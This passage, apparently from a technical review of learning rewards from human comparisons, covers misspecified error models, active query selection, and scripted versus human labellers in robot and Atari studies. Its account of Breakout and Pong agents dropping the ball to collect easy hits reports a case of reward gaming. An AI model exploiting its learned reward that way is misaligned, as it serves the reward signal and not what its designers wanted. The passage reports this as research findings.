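| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

In small random decision problems, Chan and colleagues found that every type of irrationality they tried, except one based on loss aversion, had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving task, the program learned almost nothing about the reward from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

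Boltzmann noise has the same advantage. A perfect chooser takes A over B whether the reward gap is 1 point or 10, but a Boltzmann chooser's error rate reveals the size of the gap. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* similarly finds that an agent that merely learns to act well may reveal too little about its worse options for anyone to recover its full preferences, while Boltzmann choices allow a general guarantee. Simulated designers are therefore informative partly because of how they err. If a real designer's error rate doesn't follow the reward gap this closely, the program's inferences from it will be wrong.

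Chan and colleagues also simulated biased people and had the program wrongly assume Boltzmann choice with a beta of 10. The loss from this mistake was much larger than the differences in loss between types of irrationality, and in some cases the program would have done better to keep its starting belief. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she never considers a distant one. The program assumes she compared them and concludes that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

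Learning from an answer can be worse than ignoring it, because log loss heavily penalises overconfidence. In the example with two candidates, ignoring the answer gives a log loss of 0.69. One answer from a designer with a beta of 1 lowers the expected loss to 0.58 if the program uses her true beta, but raises it to 1.35 if the program uses a beta of 5. The robot's behaviour may suffer less than these figures suggest, since the answer favours the same candidate with either beta.

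A beta of 10 also combines two mistakes, because it assumes the wrong kind of error and assumes that errors are rare. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that fitting beta would have avoided some of the damage. Chan and colleagues found that a program that assumed the right type of bias often did better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. Even a program that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better. All of these results come from simulations.

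### When small errors in the model stay small

Nobody will have a perfect model of a designer, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about learning rewards from demonstrations. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person, which is zero when both give every action the same probability.

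The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a throttle. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's in every situation, but from whom the program infers a badly wrong reward. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues construct this person by making her differ from the model only at the exact actions recorded. She might be extremely likely to set the throttle to 0.500 but not to 0.501, which is unlikely in a real person.

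The encouraging result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between person and model

It holds under these conditions:

- A single true reward explains the person's behaviour best when the program has the correct model of her. This excludes cases where several rewards fit equally well.

- The person and the model are both strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never makes her switch back.

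- The reward error is an average over the sets of demonstrations she might have given, and the divergence is an average over the situations she actually gets into under the true reward.

To illustrate the bound, suppose the only unknown is how much better A is than B, which lies between −2 and 2 and has a true value of 1. With beta set to 1, the program predicts she will choose A 73% of the time, but she chooses it 80% of the time. With unlimited answers, its estimate of the difference converges to 1.39, a squared error of 0.15. Here c is about 0.105 and the divergence is about 0.013, so the bound on the squared error is about 0.24.

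In long tasks the guarantee can be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence caused by a person's false beliefs about how actions work, but the bound grows with 1 / (1 − discount)². The discount is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, the multiplier is 100,000, so a belief error of 0.001 would allow a divergence of 100.

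The bound also covers the reward's parameters, not regret. Hong and colleagues point out that they can't bound performance without knowing where the robot will operate, because some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. This is a serious limit for reward design, because designers worry most about situations they didn't test.

Their experiments gave better results than the theory guarantees. One used a lunar landing game in which the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Many of the ten players crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled recordings, then moved their assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the learned reward fell as the model got closer, with no sudden failures. But pooling the recordings may hide individual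 habits, and each step moved the model directly towards the right answer, which researchers trying to improve a model of people can't count on.

### Errors that more data does not fix

With unlimited data, some mistakes in the model do no lasting harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites an earlier proof that this is true of any wrong value of beta in the Boltzmann model. If the designer's beta is 1 and A is better by 1 point, a program that assumes a beta of 5 infers from her 27% error rate that A is better by only 0.2 points. Every other gap shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same.

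This is compatible with the harm Ghosal and colleagues found. Their program had only five queries, and all their candidate rewards had the same overall size, so it couldn't compensate by shrinking the gaps. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) separates the two sources of error when a program fits beta to each person. Sampling error shrinks with more comparisons, but a wrong beta adds error equal to a fixed fraction of the true gap (80% in the example above).

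Other mistakes can make the learned reward badly wrong even when they are tiny. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves this, for wide classes of models, about errors in the person's discount or in how the environment responds to actions. Many different rewards produce the same behaviour at one discount but different behaviour at another, so a program with a slightly wrong discount can't tell these rewards apart and may choose one that is far from the truth. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the best-fitting reward is unique.

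Assuming that people act perfectly is even riskier. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this assumption tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

These theorems concern demonstrations. A designer who compares finished behaviours is in a better position because, as Ghosal and colleagues note, she doesn't need to predict the effects of the robot's actions, which have already happened. If the clips end early, her beliefs about what comes next matter again. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* tested this with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the same goal, but only one believed it could move through walls. A program that allowed for such beliefs could recover the right reward from choices even when the beliefs were false. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place.

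The program's model of the world can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that this adds a term to the error in the learned reward, on top of the usual sampling error.

Some preferences don't fit any Boltzmann model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. People seem to favour a and b when the log-odds are averaged over pairs that set a or b against c or d, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favour c and d. The fit isn't obviously wrong, because the 98% pair dominates the log-odds, and in a plain average of the same preferences people choose c or d about 52% of the time. With circular preferences like these, even the direction of the true preference depends on how the answers are summarised.

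### Learning biases from data

A program could learn a model of the person instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A program that assumes her errors are random can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

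Behaviour alone can't separate biases from preferences, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version the program also knew the true reward for some tasks, and in the other it started by assuming that people are close to optimal. A neural network learned how the person turns rewards into actions, and the program then searched for the reward that best explained the person's behaviour.

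The test used 12 simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot collected when it planned with the inferred reward. The first four columns of results come from the neural network, and the last comes from an exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
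|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Boltzmann | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. That is true for people who plan without random noise. But the exact planner failed almost completely with the noisy (Boltzmann) person, and on average it did worse than either learned version. A fairer test would also have given the exact planner a realistic noise model.

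The version with no known rewards depended heavily on its starting assumption, and collected only 2.6% of the maximum without initial training on optimal behaviour. The versions in the table also learned from 8,000 examples of behaviour, each covering a whole grid, and the one with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn how the person plans. A designer who answers 20 queries can't supply nearly that much data. A program could pool data from many people, but it would learn their shared biases and could still miss the ones peculiar to the designer.

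## Whether the most informative questions are harder to answer

An active method's advantage comes from the queries it chooses, so it depends on how well people answer those queries. A designer could answer 90% of ordinary comparisons correctly and still do badly on the ones the method picks.

### How a selection rule can favour hard queries

Many earlier methods chose queries by volume removal. The volume is the range of rewards that the program still considers possible, and the rule looks for the query whose answer should remove the most of it. A query's score is

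1 − Σ (predicted probability of each answer)²

where each prediction averages over the candidate rewards. With two options, the score peaks at 0.5 when the program gives each answer a 50% chance. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that this has an absurd consequence. Two identical trajectories also split the answers evenly, so a query that teaches nothing gets the highest possible score. They argue that the rule has worked in practice only because the search for the best query tends to stop before finding the true maximum.

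Queries are also hard to answer when their options are nearly identical. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal would have the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out half of the speeds. But hardly anyone could see the difference.

Information gain avoids this by subtracting the expected noise in the answer, so a pair of identical trajectories scores zero. But it subtracts only the noise that the choice formula predicts, and that prediction depends only on the difference in reward.

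This can favour options that differ in many ways at once. Suppose each feature is worth either +1 or −1 point per unit, and the program has to learn which. If two options differ by 2 units on one feature, their rewards differ by 2 points. With beta at 0.5, the formula predicts errors 27% of the time and an information gain of 0.16 bits. If the options differ by 2 units on each of nine features, their rewards differ by at least 6 points about half the time. The formula therefore predicts more reliable answers, and the gain triples to 0.49 bits. But a person would have to weigh nine trade-offs at once, and may well find the nine-feature query harder.

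### Choosing the wrong query

Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely and predict opposite answers to both query X and query Y. If people err with probability e, an answer provides

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. The program assumes that nobody errs on X, when people actually err 30% of the time. It has the right error rate for Y.

| Query | Assumed error | Expected gain | Actual error | Actual gain |
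|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 1 bit | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Y | 10% | 0.53 bits | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The method picks X, which provides less than a quarter of the information Y would have. Choosing between the two queries at random would provide 0.33 bits on average, so random querying would beat active selection here.

The program won't get even the 0.12 bits, because it treats every answer to X as certainly correct, so it permanently discards the true reward 30% of the time.

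X would still have been the right choice if people answered it wrongly less than 10% of the time. A program can therefore somewhat overestimate how accurately people answer and still choose well, as long as it correctly predicts which queries are harder.

### The study of easy questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated environments: an abstract control problem, a driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. They simulated 100 users with random rewards in each. In all four, the learned reward approached the true one faster with information gain. The table gives the average number of wrong answers, with and without an "about equal" option.

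| | Control | Driving | Tossing | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal, forced choice | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain, forced choice | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Volume removal, "about equal" allowed | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Information gain, "about equal" allowed | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The simulated users followed the choice formula, so these counts show that information gain avoids queries that are hard according to the formula. Information gain did only slightly better than random querying on this measure.

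In the user study, which tested whether people agreed, 15 people took part in the driving and tossing tasks and 12 judged a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 forced-choice queries per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every query, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

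People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, though the difference was significant only in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, they saw one trajectory based on each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison for the third task, which used the Fetch robot, because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

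This is good evidence that the formula captures part of what people find difficult. But the study compared information gain with a rule that has a known flaw, and no participant answered randomly chosen queries. Ratings of ease also don't measure accuracy. A designer who judges only by speed and never notices whether the cup is upright might find every query easy.

The researchers had asked participants to rank the features at the start so that they would answer consistently. Many real designers won't have ranked their features first. One pair of trajectories is also a weak test of a learned reward. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used a stronger test, in which ten participants compared the behaviour produced by two learned rewards in ten test environments.

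Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the human limits their approach. They also claimed in 2019 that choosing the best next query each time guarantees a nearly optimal sequence, but in the longer journal version, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), they say information gain offers no such guarantee.

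### Features, options and clip length

Telling people what to look at is one way to make a query easier. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who compared movements of a robot arm carrying coffee. In half of the conditions, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked people to focus on it. The researchers also varied whether the program started from the standard belief or their corrected one.

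Naming the feature made queries easier to answer (p = 0.002), reduced the reported workload (p = 0.002) and improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < 0.001). The improvement was larger when the program also used the corrected starting belief. However, one participant was unsure how far to prioritise the named feature over the others, and the participants' overall rankings of the conditions did not differ significantly.

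In simulation, adding the instruction to the standard starting belief led to a worse final reward than giving no instruction. This makes sense because a simulated human can weigh every feature without effort, so it gains nothing from ignoring some. A real person has limited attention and may judge one feature well but four badly. Participants received the four objectives in advance, so the study shows only that the instruction helped them apply a reward they had been given.

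Bıyık and colleagues proposed another remedy, a cost function that favours queries in which one feature differs much more than the rest. They tested it only on simulated users, which answer such queries no more accurately than others with the same difference in reward.

The number of options affects answer time as well as accuracy. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people judging whether words were positive or negative. Picking and labelling the most extreme word from a list of n took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds, while ranking the list and marking where the positive words ended took about 4.41n − 0.32 seconds. Each extra word therefore added about 0.6 seconds to the picking task and 4.4 seconds to the ranking task.

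The researchers simulated the answers, so their results don't show whether people choose less accurately from longer lists. The results also don't test the assumption in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that making queries larger doesn't change the quality of answers. Reward functions probably take longer to compare than words, because a designer has to watch the behaviour each one produces.

The formula can also predict fewer errors for longer clips, even though a person has more to watch and remember. If one robot earns 0.1 points more per step than another, the total difference is 1 point after 10 steps and 5 points after 50. With beta at 0.5, the predicted error rate falls from 38% to 8%. A rule that could choose the clip length would therefore tend to favour long clips. Long clips can sometimes be easier for a person to judge, though, because they can show things that short ones cut off,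 such as whether the robot ever reaches its goal.

### Fatigue over a session

The usual simulated designer has the same beta on the first query and the hundredth. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), people had to answer about 70 queries before the program learned to drive sensibly and about 100 before it learned to toss an object reasonably well. People may tire over a session that long, but they may also improve with practice. In an experiment in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), people who judged documents by typing a number were slower at first than those who used a slider but faster from the sixth document onwards, though faster answers aren't necessarily better.

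Fatigue could hurt active methods most near the end of a session. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, choosing queries by information gain reduced errors most in the early queries. Once the program has learned the large differences in reward, the remaining candidate reward functions often differ only in how they rank options that are close in reward.

Suppose the two remaining candidates rank the options in opposite order, and the options differ by 6 points early in the session and by 2 points late in the session. At a beta of 0.5, an early answer gives 0.72 bits and a late one 0.16. If tiredness has halved beta by the end, the late answer gives only 0.04 bits. A program that still uses a beta of 0.5 would overestimate the value of that answer almost fourfold and give it too much weight.

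Fatigue also affects when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a penalty, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop when no query's expected information exceeds its penalty. A program that doesn't allow for fatigue will overestimate how much information the late queries will provide and may continue too long.

### Information per minute

Researchers often count queries, but a designer's time is usually scarcer. The table uses the timings from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues and the number of simulated answers their program needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. The last column is the product of the two.

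| Query | Maximum information | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick and label one of four | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

The paper prints 4.3 bits for ranking, but its own formula, log₂(5!), gives 6.9.

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling but takes only 42% less time. Picking one of four takes slightly less time overall than ranking four, even though it needs more than twice as many answers. These totals depend on the simulated answers being realistic. If people rank the third and fourth words carelessly, ranking would take even longer overall than picking one.

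Single ratings can be faster than comparisons. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants gave about 14 ratings of robot behaviour per minute but 8.7 pairwise preferences. At those speeds, a rating has to provide about 62% as much information as a preference to yield the same information per minute.

Sliders may provide more information per answer but be slightly harder to use. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to say how strongly they preferred one trajectory to another. The program then predicted their other answers better than it did after ordinary choices. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which appears to report the same experiments, adds that people found pairwise choices with an "about equal" option slightly but consistently easier than the slider (p < 0.01).

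Setting the weights of a reward function is a different task from moving a slider between two trajectories. A feature query with nine possible weights can provide at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two trajectories. If that choice takes 7 seconds, the feature query's maximum information per minute is higher only if the designer answers within about 22 seconds. She may take much longer if she tries several settings and watches what the robot does with each.

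Simulations are also a poor guide to how people make such adjustments. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes a method that lets people adjust limits on several objectives. Its simulated users adjust these limits by fixed rules, but according to the paper, real decision-makers are more flexible and explore more as their confidence changes.

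Another approach is to collect many judgements at once. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface that displays a map of the situations a robot can be in, so that a person can label whole regions. With the same labelling time, agents trained this way did much better on some simple movement tasks than agents trained on individual comparisons.

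The time a program takes to choose a query also matters. In a user study of an earlier method based on volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues report that people waited about 45 seconds for each query, and several complained. If an answer takes 7 seconds and random queries appear immediately, a query that takes 45 seconds to appear must be more than seven times as informative as a random one to provide the same information per second. Faster computers and lists of prepared queries reduce the wait, but a count of queries does not include it.

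### Active against random selection

The experiments on scale feedback provide direct evidence that active selection can help with real people. When people used the slider, the program predicted their other answers better if it had chosen its queries by information gain instead of at random. People also rated the resulting behaviour higher, although the evidence for this was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). According to a curve fitted to the ratings, information gain would produce the better-rated behaviour about two times in three, or 1.95 times as often as random querying.

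A later study with human answers found no advantage for information gain over random selection. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty about the reward on 12 robot and navigation tasks. With simulated answers, about 5–15% of them wrong, information gain significantly beat random selection for three of the five. For their own method, the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.077).

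When the preference labels came from crowdworkers instead, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the human preferences well.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the labels mixed the preferences of several people, which methods designed for a single annotator couldn't represent. That is plausible, but the selected queries may also have been harder to answer. Asking the same person both selected and random queries, and repeating some of each, would help separate these explanations. If the person's repeated answers agreed much less often on the selected queries, difficulty would be at least part of the problem.

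Even in simulation, agents performed about equally well whichever active method their rewards came from, although the rewards differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences. A method can therefore need fewer queries to predict preferences well without producing noticeably better behaviour.

Active selection can also fail to help when no person answers the questions. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation, which updates a model from comparisons of its own replies without a separate reward model. AI judges made the comparisons. The active method chose the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in estimated reward.

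The selection rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that replies sampled from a capable model are already varied and informative enough for random pairs to work well. The result is little evidence about whether designers struggle with informative queries, because human difficulty in answering can't explain it and the selection rule wasn't information gain. It does show that random selection can be hard to beat for other reasons.

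Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it learned to give harmless replies, random selection sometimes caused its general abilities to collapse. Its scores on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, the average changes were under half a point. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

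## What happened when one method was run on simulated and real people

A researcher can test how well a simulated result holds for people by running the same method twice, once with a simulated user answering the queries and once with real people. Researchers have mostly done this on tasks with a built-in reward, such as the score of a video game or the distance a simulated robot walks. The agent never receives this reward. It learns a reward from comparisons of short clips and trains on that, and the researchers use the built-in reward to measure how well it does.

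The simulated user in the studies below is a scripted teacher whose answers always agree with the built-in reward, so it is more reliable than the simulated designers in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

### Robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared human labels with scripted ones on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a short description of each task, then compared clips one or two seconds long, taking 3–5 seconds per answer. For the robot tasks, the researchers trained agents on 700 human labels and, separately, on 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, to compare how efficient the two kinds are. For example, if 700 human labels train an agent about as well as 350 scripted ones, the human labels are half as efficient.

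On all but one of the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted labels and equally efficient. On the remaining task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did significantly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and rewarding this turned out to help while it was learning to walk.

In most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same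 algorithm on the real score.

These efficiency figures are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. On one robot task, the agent's progress was irregular because a contractor did not follow the labelling schedule. One author provided the labels for two of the eight robot tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the choice formula to allow for human error. Their program assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so that

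P(A over B) = 0.9 × (Boltzmann probability of A) + 0.05

With beta at 0.5 and a difference of 6 points, the change lowers the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 91%, and that chance never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. The change is meant to account for the mistakes people keep making even when one option is far better, since a Boltzmann chooser's error rate falls toward zero as the difference grows.

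A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a similar comparison on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents started from recordings of an expert player and then learned from 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons. The human labels came from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Agents trained on human labels played better than those trained on scripted labels in Beamrider, about as well in five other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

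### Mistakes and differences of aim

An agent trained on scripted labels can fail because the learned reward fits the labels badly or because the agent doesn't maximise that reward well. Ibarz and colleagues point out that with human labels, it can also fail because people make mistakes or want something other than a high score.

The researchers put the rate of human mistakes at 5–10%. To test the effect, they added mistakes to the scripted teacher's answers and retrained the agents. Mistakes at this rate had little effect in most games but were significantly harmful in Montezuma's Revenge, so they explain part of the poor human result there, but not the results in Breakout or Pong.

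In those two games, people valued hitting the ball more than scoring points. An agent trained on these preferences can earn more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offers an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The learned reward then trapped the agent in places where it repeated the same fruitless movements.

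This is some of the best direct evidence that a simulated teacher can match the human error rate and still fail to predict results with real people. Tests using a scripted teacher with 5–10% random mistakes would have predicted good results in Pong, but people's labels produced bad ones. If the 5–10% figure counts every answer that contradicts the game score, it also includes answers that the person would have defended.

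The Pong agent still improved substantially when the number of human labels rose from 3,400 to 6,800, but there was only one run at each size, so the improvement may be partly luck. A preference for hitting the ball is also not entirely wrong, since a player who never hits the ball can't score.

Some human errors had almost no effect. In Q*bert, where the player covers tiles to earn points, the reward learned from human labels did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a 25-step clip, but it still matched the game score well over 1,000 steps.

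### Comparing three reward models

Neither of those studies compared several learning methods on human labels, so neither could show whether one method's advantage over another survives. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did compare several. The standard model of a person is partial return, in which every moment of a clip counts equally and its reward depends only on the current situation and action. Kim and colleagues proposed instead that

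value of a clip = Σ weight(t) × reward(t)

where the reward at time t can depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far, and the weight on the whole clip. The program learns both from the comparisons. A single fall can then count for more than many ordinary steps, and a robot's position can be worth less if it got there by tumbling.

The researchers trained this model, the standard model and a third one, which takes earlier moments into account but weights them all equally. They used 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, with 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen queries for each, and answered the human queries themselves. They then used each learned reward to train an agent with an offline learning algorithm, which learns only from fixed recordings and doesn't let the agent try anything out. In the table, a score of 100 means expert performance for the mazes and walking tasks and complete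 success for the robot arm.

| Tasks (four datasets each) | Teacher | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

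Averaged over all 12 datasets, Preference Transformer scored about 69 with both scripted and human labels. The standard model fell from 61 to 52 when human labels replaced scripted ones, and the model with memory fell from 66 to 55. Preference Transformer's lead over the next best model grew from about 3 points to nearly 15, so the scripted results alone would have made it look only slightly better.

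The ranking also changed in the walking and hopping tasks. The model with memory was ahead by about 5 points with scripted labels and behind by about 13 with human ones. Most of this change comes from a single hopping dataset, on which scores varied by 30 points or more between training runs. Counting only the variation between training runs, the change in the average is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real.

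Although Preference Transformer's average stayed steady, its scores on individual datasets changed a lot. On one dataset from the large maze, it scored 44.5 with scripted labels and 19.6 with human ones. On the other, it scored 23.1 with scripted labels and 42.4 with human ones. These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs.

The simpler models probably did relatively worse on people's answers because the scripted teacher fitted their assumptions. The teacher adds up the reward in each clip with equal weights, as the standard model assumes, but people don't. Scripted comparisons tend to favour methods that share the script's assumptions, which is the same problem as using one formula both to generate the answers and to interpret them.

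However, the people who answered had also designed Preference Transformer, the model that did best. They were instructed to mark down clips in which the hopping robot landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further, and clips in which the maze robot had fallen over, even if it was nearer the goal. Preference Transformer was built to pick up this kind of judgement. A real designer might well want the same things, but the model's lead could be smaller if the people answering had other priorities.

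### How often people agree with a scripted teacher

Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with the scripted teacher's and report quite high disagreement in every task. In one pair of clips from the maze, the scripted teacher preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, even though that robot had flipped over, while the human preferred the other clip. The researchers warn that evaluation with scripted teachers can be misleading and call for a new benchmark.

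A rate of disagreement with a scripted teacher is not an error rate. Suppose a designer's own preferences differ from the script on a share d of pairs, and she also picks the clip she likes less with probability e, independently each time. She then disagrees with the script on a share

d × (1 − e) + (1 − d) × e

of all pairs. The table shows two designers who both disagree with it 20% of the time.

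| | Preferences that differ from the script | Mistakes by her own standards | Disagreement with the script | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless designer | 0% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| Careful designer with other aims | 17% | 5% | 20% | about 90% |

The careless designer needs a method that tolerates noise, but treating the careful designer's answers as 20% noise would discard good information. Asking each person some of the questions twice would distinguish the two cases.

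Many of the disagreements in Kim and colleagues' study must have come from careful labelling, since the instructions told the labeller to override distance when the robot was unsteady. This strengthens their warning about scripted teachers in one way, because a difference in aims remains even when people are more careful. But it also means that the disagreement is little evidence of how reliable people are.

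### The same human labels in another laboratory

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested DPPO, a method that trains an agent directly on comparisons without first learning a reward function. The paper compared it with Preference Transformer combined with an offline learning algorithm, either IQL or CQL. With human labels on six datasets of walking, running and hopping robots, DPPO averaged 78.8, while Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 with IQL and 62.2 with CQL.

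DPPO still had the highest average with scripted labels. DPPO and the IQL combination had similar results with scripted and human labels, but the CQL combination did far worse with scripted ones. DPPO's lead over the CQL combination was therefore larger with scripted labels than with human labels, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiments the new method's lead was smaller with scripted labels.

The two combinations learn their reward in the same way and differ only in the algorithm that then trains the agent. So the effect of changing the teacher depended on that algorithm, which is not involved in asking people questions. Like Kim and colleagues, An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat scripted and human preferences as interchangeable.

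An and colleagues reused Kim and colleagues' published human labels for the hopping and walking tasks. Both teams trained Preference Transformer with IQL on these labels, so their scores show how much results can differ with the same method and labels.

| Dataset | Kim and colleagues | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained robot | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Walker, partly trained robot | 71.3 | 43.3 |
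| Hopper, half expert recordings | 69.0 | 67.8 |
| Walker, half expert recordings | 110.1 | 109.8 |
| Average | 83.7 | 70.2 |

The two teams' averages differ by nearly 14 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, switching this method from scripted to human labels on the same four datasets changed its average by less than 4 points. Some of the difference between the teams is luck, since the scores in the second column varied by 26 and 40 points between runs on the first two datasets. Even so, it would be a mistake to measure the effect of real people by comparing a scripted score from one paper with a human score from another. One team has to produce both scores with the same code.

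An and colleagues left out the maze tasks because of what they call a crucial bug in the environment's implementation. This is a reason for some caution about the maze results in the earlier comparison, although the bug would presumably affect agents trained with either teacher.

### Ten labels for each task

A more recent comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), starts with far fewer answers, only 10 labelled pairs of clips. Its method, VOTP, uses a program trained on videos of human activity to measure how similar other clips are to the labelled ones, then infers preferences for thousands of unlabelled pairs from those similarities. The reward function learns from both the original and the inferred labels.

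VOTP was tested with scripted and human labels on seven datasets. The human labels for the walking and hopping tasks again came from Kim and colleagues, and four participants from outside robotics labelled the four robot-arm tasks. The last column comes from a separate test in the same paper, in which the agent trained with a reward that was always zero.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Reward always zero |
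|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, partly trained robot | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
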